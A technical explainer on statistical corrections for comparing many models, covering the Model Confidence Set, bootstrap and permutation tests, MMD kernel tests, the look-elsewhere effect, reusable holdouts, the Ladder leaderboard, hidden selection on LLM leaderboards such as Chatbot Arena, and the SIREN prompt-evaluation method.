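All the tests built on a benchmark model require the user to choose the benchmark. A team with ten language models and no incumbent may instead want to know which of them could be the best. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) gives a method for finding a set of models that contains the best one with a chosen probability, just as a confidence interval contains a true value. If several models tie for best, the set contains all of them with that probability.

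The procedure starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally good. If the test rejects, the analyst uses a fixed rule to drop the worst-performing model and repeats the test on the rest. The models that remain when the test first fails to reject form the model confidence set.

The stopping rule keeps errors from accumulating across the many tests run at the 5% level. With enough data, the procedure drops the inferior models first. Once only the best models are left, the null hypothesis is true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%. A second wrong rejection can happen only after a first, so further tests don't raise the chance of making at least one.

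The test and the dropping rule have to match, because a test can show that some model is worse without showing which one. The recommended test divides the difference between each pair of models by its standard error and takes the largest value. The rule then drops the worse model in that pair. A bootstrap like White's supplies the critical value.

Niels Aka, a master's student, tried to replicate the original Model Confidence Set simulations and found a programming error that affected some of the results. The code had paired one statistic with another statistic's rule for dropping models. Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) report in *Corrigendum to "The Model Confidence Set"* that this pairing can leave out the best model too often. They recomputed the results and now recommend the pairwise version over the version that compares each model with the average, because the pairwise version gives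 smaller sets that still contain the best models often enough.

Each model also gets a p-value, which is the largest from any test up to and including the one that would drop it. If the first three tests have p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02, the third model in the elimination order gets 0.04. At the 3% level, an analyst would stop at the second test and keep the third model in the set.

A model can remain in the set because it is good or because the data cannot rule it out. Hansen and colleagues compared 25 equations for the interest rate set by the US central bank, using quarterly data from 1979 to 2006. The data ruled out equations that ignored the previous quarter's rate, but could not separate an equation with only that rate from others that added inflation and measures of economic activity.

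Gogas's forecasting application reports the model confidence set alongside Holm's method, the Reality Check and Hansen's test.

### Simulations at the size of language-model evaluations

The guarantees for these bootstrap methods hold for large samples, but many language-model evaluations have fewer than 100 items. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared corrections at such sizes while developing evalstats, a Python package for analysing evaluation results. The simulations tested every pair of models in groups of 3, 5, 10 or 20, on 15 to 1,000 shared items, at the 5% level.

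The comparison included *max-T*, which bootstraps the critical value for the largest standardised difference, much like a standardised Reality Check for pairs. Romano–Wolf is the stepwise version of max-T, here taken from another of their 2005 papers. The comparison also included Shaffer's method, which refines Holm's using logic instead of resampling. If models A and B differ, model C cannot equal both, so fewer null hypotheses can still be true and the remaining tests can be more lenient.

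In the table, "error" is the family-wise error rate, and "power" is how often the truly best model was significantly different from every other model. The simulated figures are averages over all sample sizes. The real data are subsets of benchmark results, with three or five models and 10 to 100 items.

| Correction | Simulated right-or-wrong scores: error / power | Simulated continuous scores: error / power | Real right-or-wrong scores: error / power |
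|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% / 21.0% | 3.1% / 39.3% | 2.0% / 12.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% / 21.9% | 3.1% / 40.5% | 2.0% / 13.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% / 22.8% | 3.1% / 41.6% | 2.0% / 15.1% |
| max-T | 3.5% / 21.9% | 4.0% / 40.4% | 4.2% / 12.7% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% / 22.8% | 4.0% / 41.5% | 4.2% / 14.3% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% / 22.9% | 4.9% / 41.6% | 3.8% / 14.4% |

Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items, but the table gives little reason to prefer it to Shaffer's method, which had almost the same power on simulated data and slightly more on real data. The error rates come from cases in which all the models were equally good, so they test only weak control. Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer share the same error rate because they differ only after a first rejection, which in these cases is already an error.

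Resampling was least reliable with few items. On real data, Romano–Wolf had an error rate of 7.8% with 10 items, 4.6% with 15 and 3.1% with 20. Westfall–Young's error rate was close to 5% on continuous scores at every size, but reached 6.9% on simulated right-or-wrong scores with 50 items. Arawjo recommends Shaffer's method for fewer than 30 items. He also recommends it at any size if a model has fewer than five right or fewer than five wrong answers, because resampling can then give too many false alarms.

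Resampling gains so little here because Bonferroni is only slightly too strict for comparisons of this kind. Twenty models form 190 pairs. If the models' scores are independent and equally noisy, the correct large-sample critical value for the largest difference is 3.54 standard errors, and Bonferroni's is 3.65. Resampling helps much more with a large set of near-copies. Suppose an analyst compares 100 filters with one benchmark model, and the filters' results have a correlation of 0.9 with one another. Resampling lowers the critical value from about 3.3 to 2.4 standard errors. A filter that is 2.5 standard errors better than the benchmark then has about a 55% chance of being detected, up from about 21%.

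## How the Reality Check compares with corrections for tuned tests

The Reality Check and the permutation test that repeats its bandwidth search in every shuffle correct for the search in the same way. Both compare the largest of several statistics with the distribution of that maximum, which the analyst obtains by rerunning the whole search on data for which the null hypothesis holds. The Reality Check uses the bootstrap to produce these data, while kernel tests shuffle labels.

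*MMD-FUSE* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) relies on Hemerik and Goeman's theorem that such shuffling is valid for any statistic and any number of shuffles. When no two values tie, B shuffles at level α give a false-alarm rate of exactly ⌊(B + 1)α⌋/(B + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. At the 5% level, the rate is 5% with either 19 or 999 shuffles. Extra shuffles improve power and make the verdict depend less on which shuffles the analyst drew.

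| | Reality Check | Permutation test that repeats the bandwidth search |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does any candidate beat the benchmark model? | Do the two samples come from different distributions? |
| Null hypothesis | Every candidate's true advantage is zero or negative | The two distributions are identical |
| Use of the winner | Someone may adopt it | None after the test |
| Simulating the null hypothesis | Resample the data, then subtract each candidate's observed average | Shuffle the labels |
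| Steps to repeat | Averaging the candidates' results and taking the largest | Every step that used the labels, including any training |
| Validity | Large samples | Any sample size, if the points are exchangeable |
| Time series | Resample blocks of days | Ordinary shuffling is not valid |

### Different questions and different null hypotheses

A company tests ten filters to learn which one to use. An analyst who tries ten bandwidths on the two regions of villages only wants to know whether the distribution of houses differs between them, and doesn't need the winning bandwidth afterwards.

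With Gaussian kernels, all ten bandwidths share one null hypothesis, because the true MMD is zero at every bandwidth if the two distributions are the same and above zero at every bandwidth if they differ. Weak and strong control are therefore equivalent for the bandwidths. The distinction matters for the filters because some of them may be real improvements while others are not.

White's null hypothesis is a set of inequalities, and the Reality Check loses power by assuming the least favourable case, in which every candidate performs exactly as well as the benchmark model. Under the kernel test's null hypothesis, the true MMD is exactly zero for every bandwidth, so the test doesn't need this assumption. Including an insensitive bandwidth still reduces power somewhat, because its chance fluctuations can raise the maximum in the shuffled data.

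Rejecting the kernel null hypothesis supports only the claim that the two distributions differ in some way, perhaps just in their spread. Two filters can give prompts very different scores and still be equally accurate, so a two-sample test on their scores cannot replace the Reality Check.

The engineers also cannot make the Reality Check exact just by replacing the bootstrap with random sign reversals. Suppose they toss a coin for each prompt and, on tails, reverse the sign of every new filter's advantage on that prompt. With one new filter this is the exact coin-flip test, because an equally accurate filter is as likely to win a disagreement with the old filter as to lose it. With two new filters, equal accuracy is not enough to make the test exact. Imagine that both lose to the old filter on the same 4% of prompts, the first wins alone on another 4%, and the second wins alone on a further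 4%. Each has a true advantage of zero, but reversing the signs creates prompts on which they win together, which never happens in reality. The test still works in large samples because the correlation between the filters stays the same.

### Why White's bootstrap fails for MMD

White's theorem does not cover a Reality Check that uses kernels as the candidates and their MMD estimates as the scores, because the usual MMD estimate does not behave like an average under the null hypothesis.

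Pair each house in one region with a house in the other. The estimate then averages the quantity

h = k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(y, x′)

over all combinations of two pairs, (x, y) and (x′, y′). Now fix the pair (x, y) and average over every possible second pair. If the two distributions are the same, x is on average as similar to x′ as to y′, so the first and third terms cancel. The second and fourth cancel for the same reason. The result is zero wherever x and y happen to be, so no single pair has any influence of its own, and only combinations of pairs matter. Statisticians call such a statistic *degenerate*.

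The chance error in an ordinary average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so White multiplies by √n and gets a normal distribution in the limit. The chance error in a degenerate MMD estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Multiplied by √n, the estimate goes to zero and leaves no distribution from which to take a critical value. Multiplied by n, it has the limit given in *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020),

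Σ λ_l (z_l² − 2),

where the z_l are independent normal variables with variance 2 and the weights λ_l depend on the kernel and the data distribution. This limit is skewed, with a long tail above zero. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) derives a limit of the same type for samples of different sizes.

White's resampling recipe fails as well, as the simplest kernel shows. For single numbers and the linear kernel k(a, b) = ab, MMD² is the squared difference between the two averages. Let D be the observed difference divided by its standard error. Under the null hypothesis D is approximately standard normal, and D² exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases. A bootstrap resample gives D + e, where e is also approximately standard normal. Subtracting the observed value, as White does, leaves

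(D + e)² − D² = e² + 2De.

The correct null distribution is that of e² alone. The extra term 2De does not disappear in large samples, because under the null hypothesis D is typically about one standard error at any sample size. The term also raises the critical value most when D is large. The analyst therefore rejects only when D is more than about 3.97 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96. The false-alarm rate drops from 5% to less than 0.01%, and the test misses most real differences. If the true difference is three standard errors, the bootstrap version detects it 17% of the time, compared with 85% for the correct test.

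The fix in this example is to subtract D before squaring instead of subtracting D² afterwards. Arcones and Giné published a general version in 1992. They adjust the kernel to remove the observed averages before inserting the resampled points, as *Distance Covariance in Metric Spaces* (2017), a thesis on a related independence test, explains.

*A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) multiplies each h by two random weights with mean zero, one for each pair of points involved, instead of resampling points. If the weights are +1 or −1, a weight of −1 has the same effect as swapping the two points in a pair, because swapping x and y reverses the sign of h. Swapping changes nothing under the null hypothesis, so *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021), the paper that introduced MMDAgg, proves that this version is valid at any sample size. For time series, the 2014 method gives neighbouring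 days similar weights, much as White resamples blocks. Its guarantee then holds only in large samples, so the kernel test loses its main advantage over the Reality Check.

The closest equivalent of the Reality Check for ordinary MMD is in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, which uses normally distributed weights to simulate the estimates for several kernels jointly. Its guarantee, like White's, applies to large samples.

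White's bootstrap works with the linear-time MMD estimate that *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* used for selective inference, because that estimate is a simple average over groups of four points. Each group is an observation, each kernel is a candidate, and zero replaces the benchmark model's score. But under the null hypothesis, with 500 points in each sample, the linear-time estimate has about 22 times the standard deviation of the usual one. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) and *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) rearrange the MMD calculation in other ways that also give a normal limit.

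Degeneracy arises only when the two distributions are equal. If they differ, the usual estimate is approximately normal in large samples. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) uses a different bootstrap for each case.

### Settings that have no meaning under the null hypothesis

An older body of theory covers both the choice of a bandwidth and the choice of a forecasting model. The statistician Robert Davies studied tests with a parameter that exists only if the null hypothesis is false, in papers from 1977 and 1987. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes how particle physicists use this work. A new particle would appear as a bump in the number of collisions recorded near its mass. If there is no particle, there is no true mass, and the best-fitting mass reflects only noise. The standard theory of such tests assumes that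 estimates approach a true value as the data grow, so it gives the wrong critical value here.

A bandwidth is a parameter of this kind. If the two regions have the same distribution of houses, there is no difference to detect and so no correct bandwidth. Likewise, a measurement unrelated to survival has no "optimal" cutpoint. Economists meet the problem when they test whether a relationship changed at some unknown date, which Donald Andrews studied in 1993. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, derived tests with the best large-sample power for this and similar problems. The null distribution often depends on unknown features of the data, so no general table of critical values exists. In *Inference When a Nuisance Parameter Is Not Identified under the Null Hypothesis* (1996), Bruce Hansen (not Peter Hansen, who revised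 the Reality Check) showed how to simulate that distribution.

In the Reality Check, the corresponding parameter is the identity of the best candidate. If all the candidates perform only as well as the benchmark model, none of them is the best. White notes the similarity to Andrews's unknown dates.

### Why the inflation stays bounded over a continuous range

A bandwidth can take infinitely many values, so a Bonferroni correction for all of them would never reject anything. Davies found a usable limit by treating the statistic as a random curve. *The Greedy Bump Bias* (2026) describes this step as reducing the problem to the extremes of Gaussian or chi-square processes. In the Gaussian case, the statistic S(θ) has a standard normal distribution at each setting θ. For its maximum to exceed a critical value c, the curve must either start above c or cross c from below at least once. The probability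 is therefore at most the chance of starting above c plus the expected number of upward crossings:

P(max S(θ) > c) ≤ Φ(−c) + L × exp(−c²/2) / (2π).

Here Φ(−c) is the false-alarm rate for a single fixed setting. L measures how much the curve can vary over the range. It is large if the range is wide or the correlation between neighbouring settings falls quickly.

Suppose an analyst computes the linear-time MMD at bandwidths from one-eighth of the median distance to eight times the median, a range of six doublings. The statistics at two bandwidths have a correlation of 0.8 if one bandwidth is double the other, and the correlation falls like a bell curve with the number of doublings between them. Then L is about 4.0, and a naive 5% test has a false-alarm rate of at most 21.5%, whether the analyst tries seven bandwidths in this range or a million. A critical value of 2.35 is enough to bring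 the rate down to 5%. Bonferroni would require 3.89 for a thousand bandwidths and 5.33 for a million.

In Davies's example of a regression line that changes slope at an unknown point, the naive 5% test gave false alarms 20.8% of the time.

The 1987 paper also showed how to correct a p-value without knowing the correlations. The analyst adds up all the rises and falls of the observed curve to get its total variation V, and computes

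p ≈ Φ(−M) + V × exp(−M²/2) / √(8π),

where M is the observed maximum. With a maximum of 2.5 and a total variation of 3.2, which is typical for the bandwidth example, a naive p-value of 0.006 becomes 0.034. This needs no resampling, but it does need a statistic that is normal at each setting. The usual MMD estimate is not, so for that the analyst still has to shuffle.

The limit can also be expressed as an effective number of independent regions. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, simulated a search for a bump anywhere on a mass scale from 0 to 120. In 100 simulations without a signal, they counted upward crossings of a low level, where crossings are common, and used Davies's formula to extrapolate to high levels, where they are rare. The range was equivalent to about 5.6 independent regions, and the extrapolation agreed well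 with the tail of about a million simulations.

A Bonferroni correction for six tests would still be too small, because the search also adjusts the mass within each region to fit the fluctuation as closely as possible. This adjustment matters more for higher peaks. In the simulated search, correcting for the whole search multiplies the naive p-value by about 22 for a peak three standard errors high and by about 36 for a peak five standard errors high. When the ATLAS experiment reported the Higgs boson in 2012, correcting for the search between 110 and 600 GeV raised the p-value from 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of about 100.

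A bounded critical value also preserves power, because the statistic of a truly better candidate keeps growing in proportion to √n. White therefore thought a growing candidate set acceptable if the candidates are similar enough to keep the critical value bounded. This argument fails for very flexible candidates. Biggs and colleagues warn that a search over complex neural-network kernels might memorise which point belongs to which sample in every shuffle. The maximum statistic would then be about as high for shuffled labels as for the true ones, so the test would have almost no power, although its false-alarm rate would stay at 5%.

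### What a Reality Check rejection means

A Reality Check rejection is evidence that at least one candidate beats the benchmark model, but it does not remove the winner's curse from the winning score. Suppose the best of ten unrelated filters is right on 42 of the 60 prompts where it disagrees with the benchmark and wrong on the other 18, a result that is significant after correction. Its apparent gain is 24 prompts out of 500, or 4.8 percentage points, and the Reality Check leaves that figure unchanged.

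The same bootstrap can, however, give a lower limit on the winner's true gain. White compares constructing the critical value to inverting a confidence interval. For these ten filters, there is a 95% chance that no filter's observed lead exceeds its true expected lead by more than about 20 prompts. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the winner's true gain is at least 4 prompts in 500, or 0.8 percentage points. They need fresh prompts to get an unbiased estimate of the gain.

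A significant gain in accuracy also doesn't show how the false-positive rate changed. The winning filter's 42 wins might all be on harmful prompts and its 18 losses all on harmless ones. With 300 harmless prompts in the sample, its observed false-positive rate would then be six percentage points higher than the old filter's.

The engineers could try to test the false-positive rate directly by defining a threshold's advantage as the 1% limit minus the share of harmless prompts it flags, but the bootstrap is unreliable for such rare events. If a threshold flags none of 50 harmless prompts, it flags none in any resample, so the p-value is zero if that threshold is the only candidate. But a filter with a true false-positive rate of 2% has a 36% chance of flagging none of 50. The exact calculation for decision thresholds would not certify a 1% limit with so few prompts.

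Finally, the winner may not be the best candidate, and White's proof alone doesn't guarantee that it even beats the benchmark model. Grosso and colleagues make the same point about searches across several types of particle decay, where rejecting the joint null hypothesis shows a signal in at least one type but not which one. In large samples, Romano and Wolf's proof of strong control supports the claim that the winner beats the benchmark, but another filter may still be better. White proves only that the probability of the best candidate ranking first approaches one as the data grow. Suppose that, on 500 prompts, one filter has a true win rate of 65% across its 60 disagreements and another has a true win rate of 60%. If their results are uncorrelated, the weaker filter scores higher about a quarter of the time.

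## Searches that are adaptive or whose size is unknown

The Reality Check requires every candidate's result on every observation, including the candidates that did badly. The choice of candidates also must not depend on the data. Work on AI systems often breaks both requirements, because companies seldom publish results for the versions that did badly, and engineers look at one version's score before deciding what to build next.

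### When earlier scores suggest the next candidate

A search is *adaptive* if earlier results influence later candidates. The bootstrap cannot reproduce such a search because it only rescores the filters the engineers built. A different sample of prompts would have changed the early scores and led the engineers to build different filters.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how much an adaptive search can inflate measured accuracy. Suppose someone makes 100 filters that guess at random and learns how many of the 500 prompts each one gets right. They keep the 50 or so that scored at least 50% and combine them into a final filter by majority vote. The best of the 100 random filters gets about 55.6% right by luck. The final filter gets about 60% right, because each filter in the vote leans slightly towards the correct labels of these prompts. On new prompts,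 the final filter is right half the time.

A Bonferroni correction for 101 candidates gives the final filter a p-value of about 0.0004 against a fixed accuracy of 50%. The Reality Check would also reject, because it treats the final filter as if it had existed before anyone saw a score. But the final filter depends on which of the 100 its maker kept, so there are 2^100 possible final filters. A Bonferroni correction for all of them would require a lead of about 26 percentage points, instead of the 7 required for 101 candidates.

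An analyst can do the same thing without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. The simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training set and checked each one on the held-out set. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest confirmed variables into a classifier and tested it on the same held-out set. Its measured accuracy was 63%, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

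### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can do anything with the training set, but can only send *queries* about the held-out set. A query asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy. For each query, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
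2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, return the training average.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out average plus random noise, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering once the budget reaches zero.

The procedure also adds random noise to the threshold. In the second step, the analyst learns only that the training average was about right, which reveals very little about the held-out items. Only queries on which the analyst has overfitted the training set use up the budget.

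The noise limits overfitting by providing *differential privacy*, a guarantee originally developed to protect people's records. Under this guarantee, changing any single held-out item barely changes the probability of any answer. Whatever the analyst builds from those answers therefore also depends very little on any single item, so it cannot closely fit the chance features of the held-out sample. The majority-vote attack relies on identifying which random filters scored slightly above 50%. On 500 prompts, random filters' scores typically differ from 50% by only about two points, and noise or a threshold of that size hides most of the difference.

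In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number n of held-out items, as long as the number of overfitted queries grows more slowly than n². In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, though its answers could be off by up to the threshold of 0.04. When Dwork and colleagues weakly linked 20 of the variables to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout. They used less noise than their proof requires, so the proof does not cover the experiment.

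Their second algorithm, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this filter do much worse here than in training?", and stops after a fixed number of yeses. This limits how many different sequences of answers the analyst can receive. Suppose the engineers ask 100 such questions and may receive at most two yeses. There are then 5,051 possible sequences, so they could end up with at most 5,051 different filters. A Bonferroni correction for all of them requires a lead of about 4.3 standard errors. With 100 unrestricted yes-or-no answers, the correction would require nearly 12.

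### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, such as those on Kaggle. Participants submit predictions for a test set whose labels are hidden, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The Ladder changes the displayed score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by at least a fixed step, and it rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of that step. If the step is one percentage point and the previous best is 87%, a submission that gets 87.6% right leaves the displayed score at 87%, and one that gets 88.3% right raises it to 88%.

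A score between 0% and 100% can rise by one point at most about 100 times, however many submissions the participant makes. The feedback consists only of when those rises happened and how large they were, which limits the number of models that the participant could have been led to build. Blum and Hardt apply a Bonferroni-style bound to all of these possible models. For step η, n labels and t submissions, the displayed score differs from the true accuracy of the best submission by more than ε + η with probability at most

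exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × log(4t/η) + 1).

A smaller step makes the displayed score more precise but reveals more about the labels. With the best step, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), compared with 1/n^(1/2) for models fixed in advance.

Rounding without the step requirement gives little protection. The majority-vote attack works when rounding is no coarser than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle rounded to 0.001 percentage points. In Blum and Hardt's experiment with 4,000 labels, the attack made random guesses look far better than 50% on a leaderboard with Kaggle's rounding. With the Ladder, the score's error was no larger than that of the best of the same number of random guesses. A participant who submits 100 random guesses sets only about five new records on average, so the Ladder reveals very few guesses worth combining.

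The right step is hard to know before a competition starts, so the experiment used a version that sets it automatically by requiring each improvement to exceed one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because it doesn't account for the adaptive choices or the number of tests.

They also replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams in a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. This shows that the method does little harm to an honest competition, but not that it helps, because the original leaderboard showed little overfitting.

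The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

### How much data the guarantees require

Suppose an organiser wants to evaluate 1,000 models and be 95% confident that no reported accuracy is off by more than five points. The published bounds give these requirements:

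| Method | Labelled items needed |
|---|---|
| One test set, all models fixed in advance | 2,100 |
| The Ladder, which reports only the best score so far | 350,000 |
| A fresh test set for every model | 2.1 million |
| Thresholdout, with a budget of ten overfitted queries | 69 million |

At this scale, Thresholdout's guarantee is useless, because collecting a fresh test set for every model would take far fewer items. Thresholdout would need fewer items only if the number of queries were more than about 3,000 times the budget. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) improved the bounds for related methods, but found that even the improved bounds beat fresh test sets only with extremely large samples.

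*On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) shows that the number of items needed to answer k arbitrary adaptive queries grows at least in proportion to √k. This holds for every method that runs in a reasonable time, under a standard cryptographic assumption. For queries fixed in advance, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of k. The Ladder avoids the √k limit because it does not report an accurate score for every submission.

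These bounds cover even an analyst who is trying to overfit, and most are not. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions found little overfitting to the public test sets. Blum and Hardt suggest this is partly because analysts who use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) points out that ordinary held-out sets remain far more common than either algorithm.

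### Twenty-seven private variants

Thresholdout and the Ladder work only if someone controls access to the data from the start. They cannot help a reader who sees only a published score and does not know how many versions the company tried.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented such a case on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The votes produce a widely followed ranking. The site let some companies test several variants at once and publish only the one they preferred. In a sample of comparisons from January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. Google had tested ten private variants on the main leaderboard.

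Singh and several of the other researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They learned of the private testing in November 2024, when they asked the organisers why one of Cohere's models appeared in so few comparisons. The next month, the organisers published a policy in which they promised to show models at consistent rates, but Singh and colleagues report that large differences persisted.

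The private scores are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much Meta gained. To estimate the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck can easily produce a 17-point gap and move a model several places. The best of 27 identical copies with the same margin of error would score just over 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, but some of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

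The study also simulated the gain from private testing, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for ten variants and another about 50 points for twenty. The simulated variants differed in true quality, so part of the gain came from picking a better model.

Singh and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to test models before release. They recommend limiting each company to about three private variants at a time and publishing every score permanently.

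### How many hidden tries a margin can survive

Without such disclosure, a reader can still ask how large a hidden search would have to be to make a published lead unconvincing. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, answer this for a company that privately scores k variants, publishes the best, and claims to beat a fixed competitor. Like White, they use the null hypothesis that no variant is truly better than the competitor, and take the least favourable case, in which every variant is exactly as good as the competitor.

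Let z be the published lead divided by its standard error. If the leads are approximately normal and every pair of them has the same correlation r, each lead is the sum of a part that all the variants share and a part of its own. The chance that the best of k useless variants leads by more than z is

P = E[1 − Φ((z − √r × G)/√(1 − r))^k],

where G is the shared part, a standard normal variable, and E averages over its possible values. Once G is fixed, the variants are independent, so the chance that all of them stay below z is the chance for one, raised to the power k. Selection can exploit only the separate parts, because shared luck raises all the variants together. The statistician Charles Dunnett used the same formula in 1955 to compare several treatments with one control.

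The correlation between leads depends on two correlations between scores. If the company's variants have correlation ρ_w with one another and ρ_b with the competitor, then

r = (1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b)/(2 − 2ρ_b).

Even unrelated scores give r = 0.5, because every lead subtracts the same competitor's score. With ρ_b = 0.5, r equals ρ_w, and the formula gives these results for 27 variants at the 5% level:

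| Correlation between variants | Critical value, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 27 |
| 0.42 | 2.8 | 19 |
| 0.56 | 2.7 | 14 |
| 0.71 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 0.86 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 |

Yang and Chen report the range of 5 to 19 independent tries for the correlations they consider. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* uses a simpler measure, k² divided by the sum of all the squared correlations. This measure would count 27 variants with a correlation of 0.56 as about three independent tries, which gives a critical value of 2.1, whereas the exact formula gives 2.7. The paper does not claim that its measure describes the maximum for every pattern of correlations.

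Since k is unknown, Yang and Chen find the largest k for which P is still at most 5%. They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. The top model led a competitor by 2.61 standard errors. With that lead, P would stay within 5% for 13 hidden tries if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.42, and for 17 if the minimum were 0.56. A Bonferroni correction, which assumes nothing about the correlation, allows 11. Allowing 27 tries would require a minimum correlation of 0.69, or 0.85 after accounting for errors in the estimated standard error and ρ_b.

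The minimum correlation matters because the average can be high even when one variant is unlike the rest. If 26 variants are near-copies and one is very different, the different one still gives the company a second, nearly independent chance of a lucky score.

Hidden selection was a secondary problem on this leaderboard. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that one company's model beat another company's model ranked next to it. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to pass even an uncorrected 5% test, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. The leads were small partly because models ranked next to each other on a crowded leaderboard necessarily have similar scores. The higher-ranked models may still have been better, but the benchmarks could not show it. Of the three claims that did pass, only one survived a Bonferroni correction for 27 tries. Yang and Chen took that number from the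 Chatbot Arena case, and there is no evidence that the companies behind these models ran 27 tries.

### Why the correlation must match the ranked score

The formula requires an estimate of how similar a company's variants are. The obvious method is to pool all the benchmark questions and measure how often two variants are right on the same ones. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 mathematics problems. The pooled correlation was 0.90.

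But the leaderboard ranks models by the plain average of their benchmark scores, so a small benchmark counts as much as a large one, even though its score varies more by chance. GSM8K had under 9% of the questions but caused about 91% of the chance variation in the average of the two scores. The variants' results had a correlation of 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU, so the correlation of the ranked score was only 0.46. With ρ_b = 0.5, 27 tries count as about 17 independent ones at that correlation, but as about 4 at the pooled correlation of 0.90. An analyst who used the pooled figure would therefore correct far too little.

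The correlation of 0.46 assumes that repeating the benchmark means drawing new questions on the same subjects. If a repeat could also draw different subjects, MMLU's score would vary more, because it covers only 57 of them. MMLU would then have more influence on the average, and the correlation would rise to 0.92. The analyst has to decide which kind of repeat the claim is about before choosing a correlation.

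The true correlation within a hidden family is also unknown. In 12 public families of models, the average correlation between members ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, but the least similar pairs in some families that Yang and Chen trained had correlations of only 0.42 to 0.45. The formula also assumes that the company fixed its variants before seeing any scores. Yang and Chen therefore ask leaderboards to collect both a count of each company's candidates and a record of how it chose them.

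### Freezing a shortlist and splitting the rest

Corrections such as Bonferroni and the Reality Check limit errors across all the winners that the data might have produced, but a company that has already chosen a winner may want a guarantee for that particular model. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated a set of candidates in which one was truly four standard errors better than the rest. They calculated a Bonferroni-corrected 90% confidence interval for whichever candidate came first. The interval contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won.

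Neufeld and colleagues argue for methods that are valid given the choice actually made, while accepting that these can have almost no power. Selective inference is one such method, but it needs the scores of the candidates that were not chosen, so it cannot be used when the search is hidden. Data splitting does not need those scores and is valid however adaptive the search was, provided that the search never used the test data.

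SIREN, a method by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, builds on data splitting for teams that tune prompts automatically:

1. Run the tuning on one set of items, and freeze a shortlist of prompts.
2. Take a separate pool of items and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score the shortlist on one half, and give each prompt a weight that rises with its score.
4. Measure the prompts on the other half, and average the results using those weights.
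5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the estimates.

A bootstrap gives confidence intervals by randomly reweighting the items, so the team does not have to rerun the tuning. It accounts for the effects an item can have on both the weights and the measured scores.

The guarantee holds for large samples, and only if the pool was not used in the tuning, the shortlist stays fixed, and the weights change smoothly with the scores. If the method instead picks the top prompt in each split, a tiny change in the scores can switch the choice between two near-equal prompts. In a simulation of such near-ties, the coverage of the 95% intervals fell to 89.8% when the method picked the top prompt, and stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with smooth weights. The guarantee takes the finished shortlist as given, so it does not cover what a new tuning run would produce.

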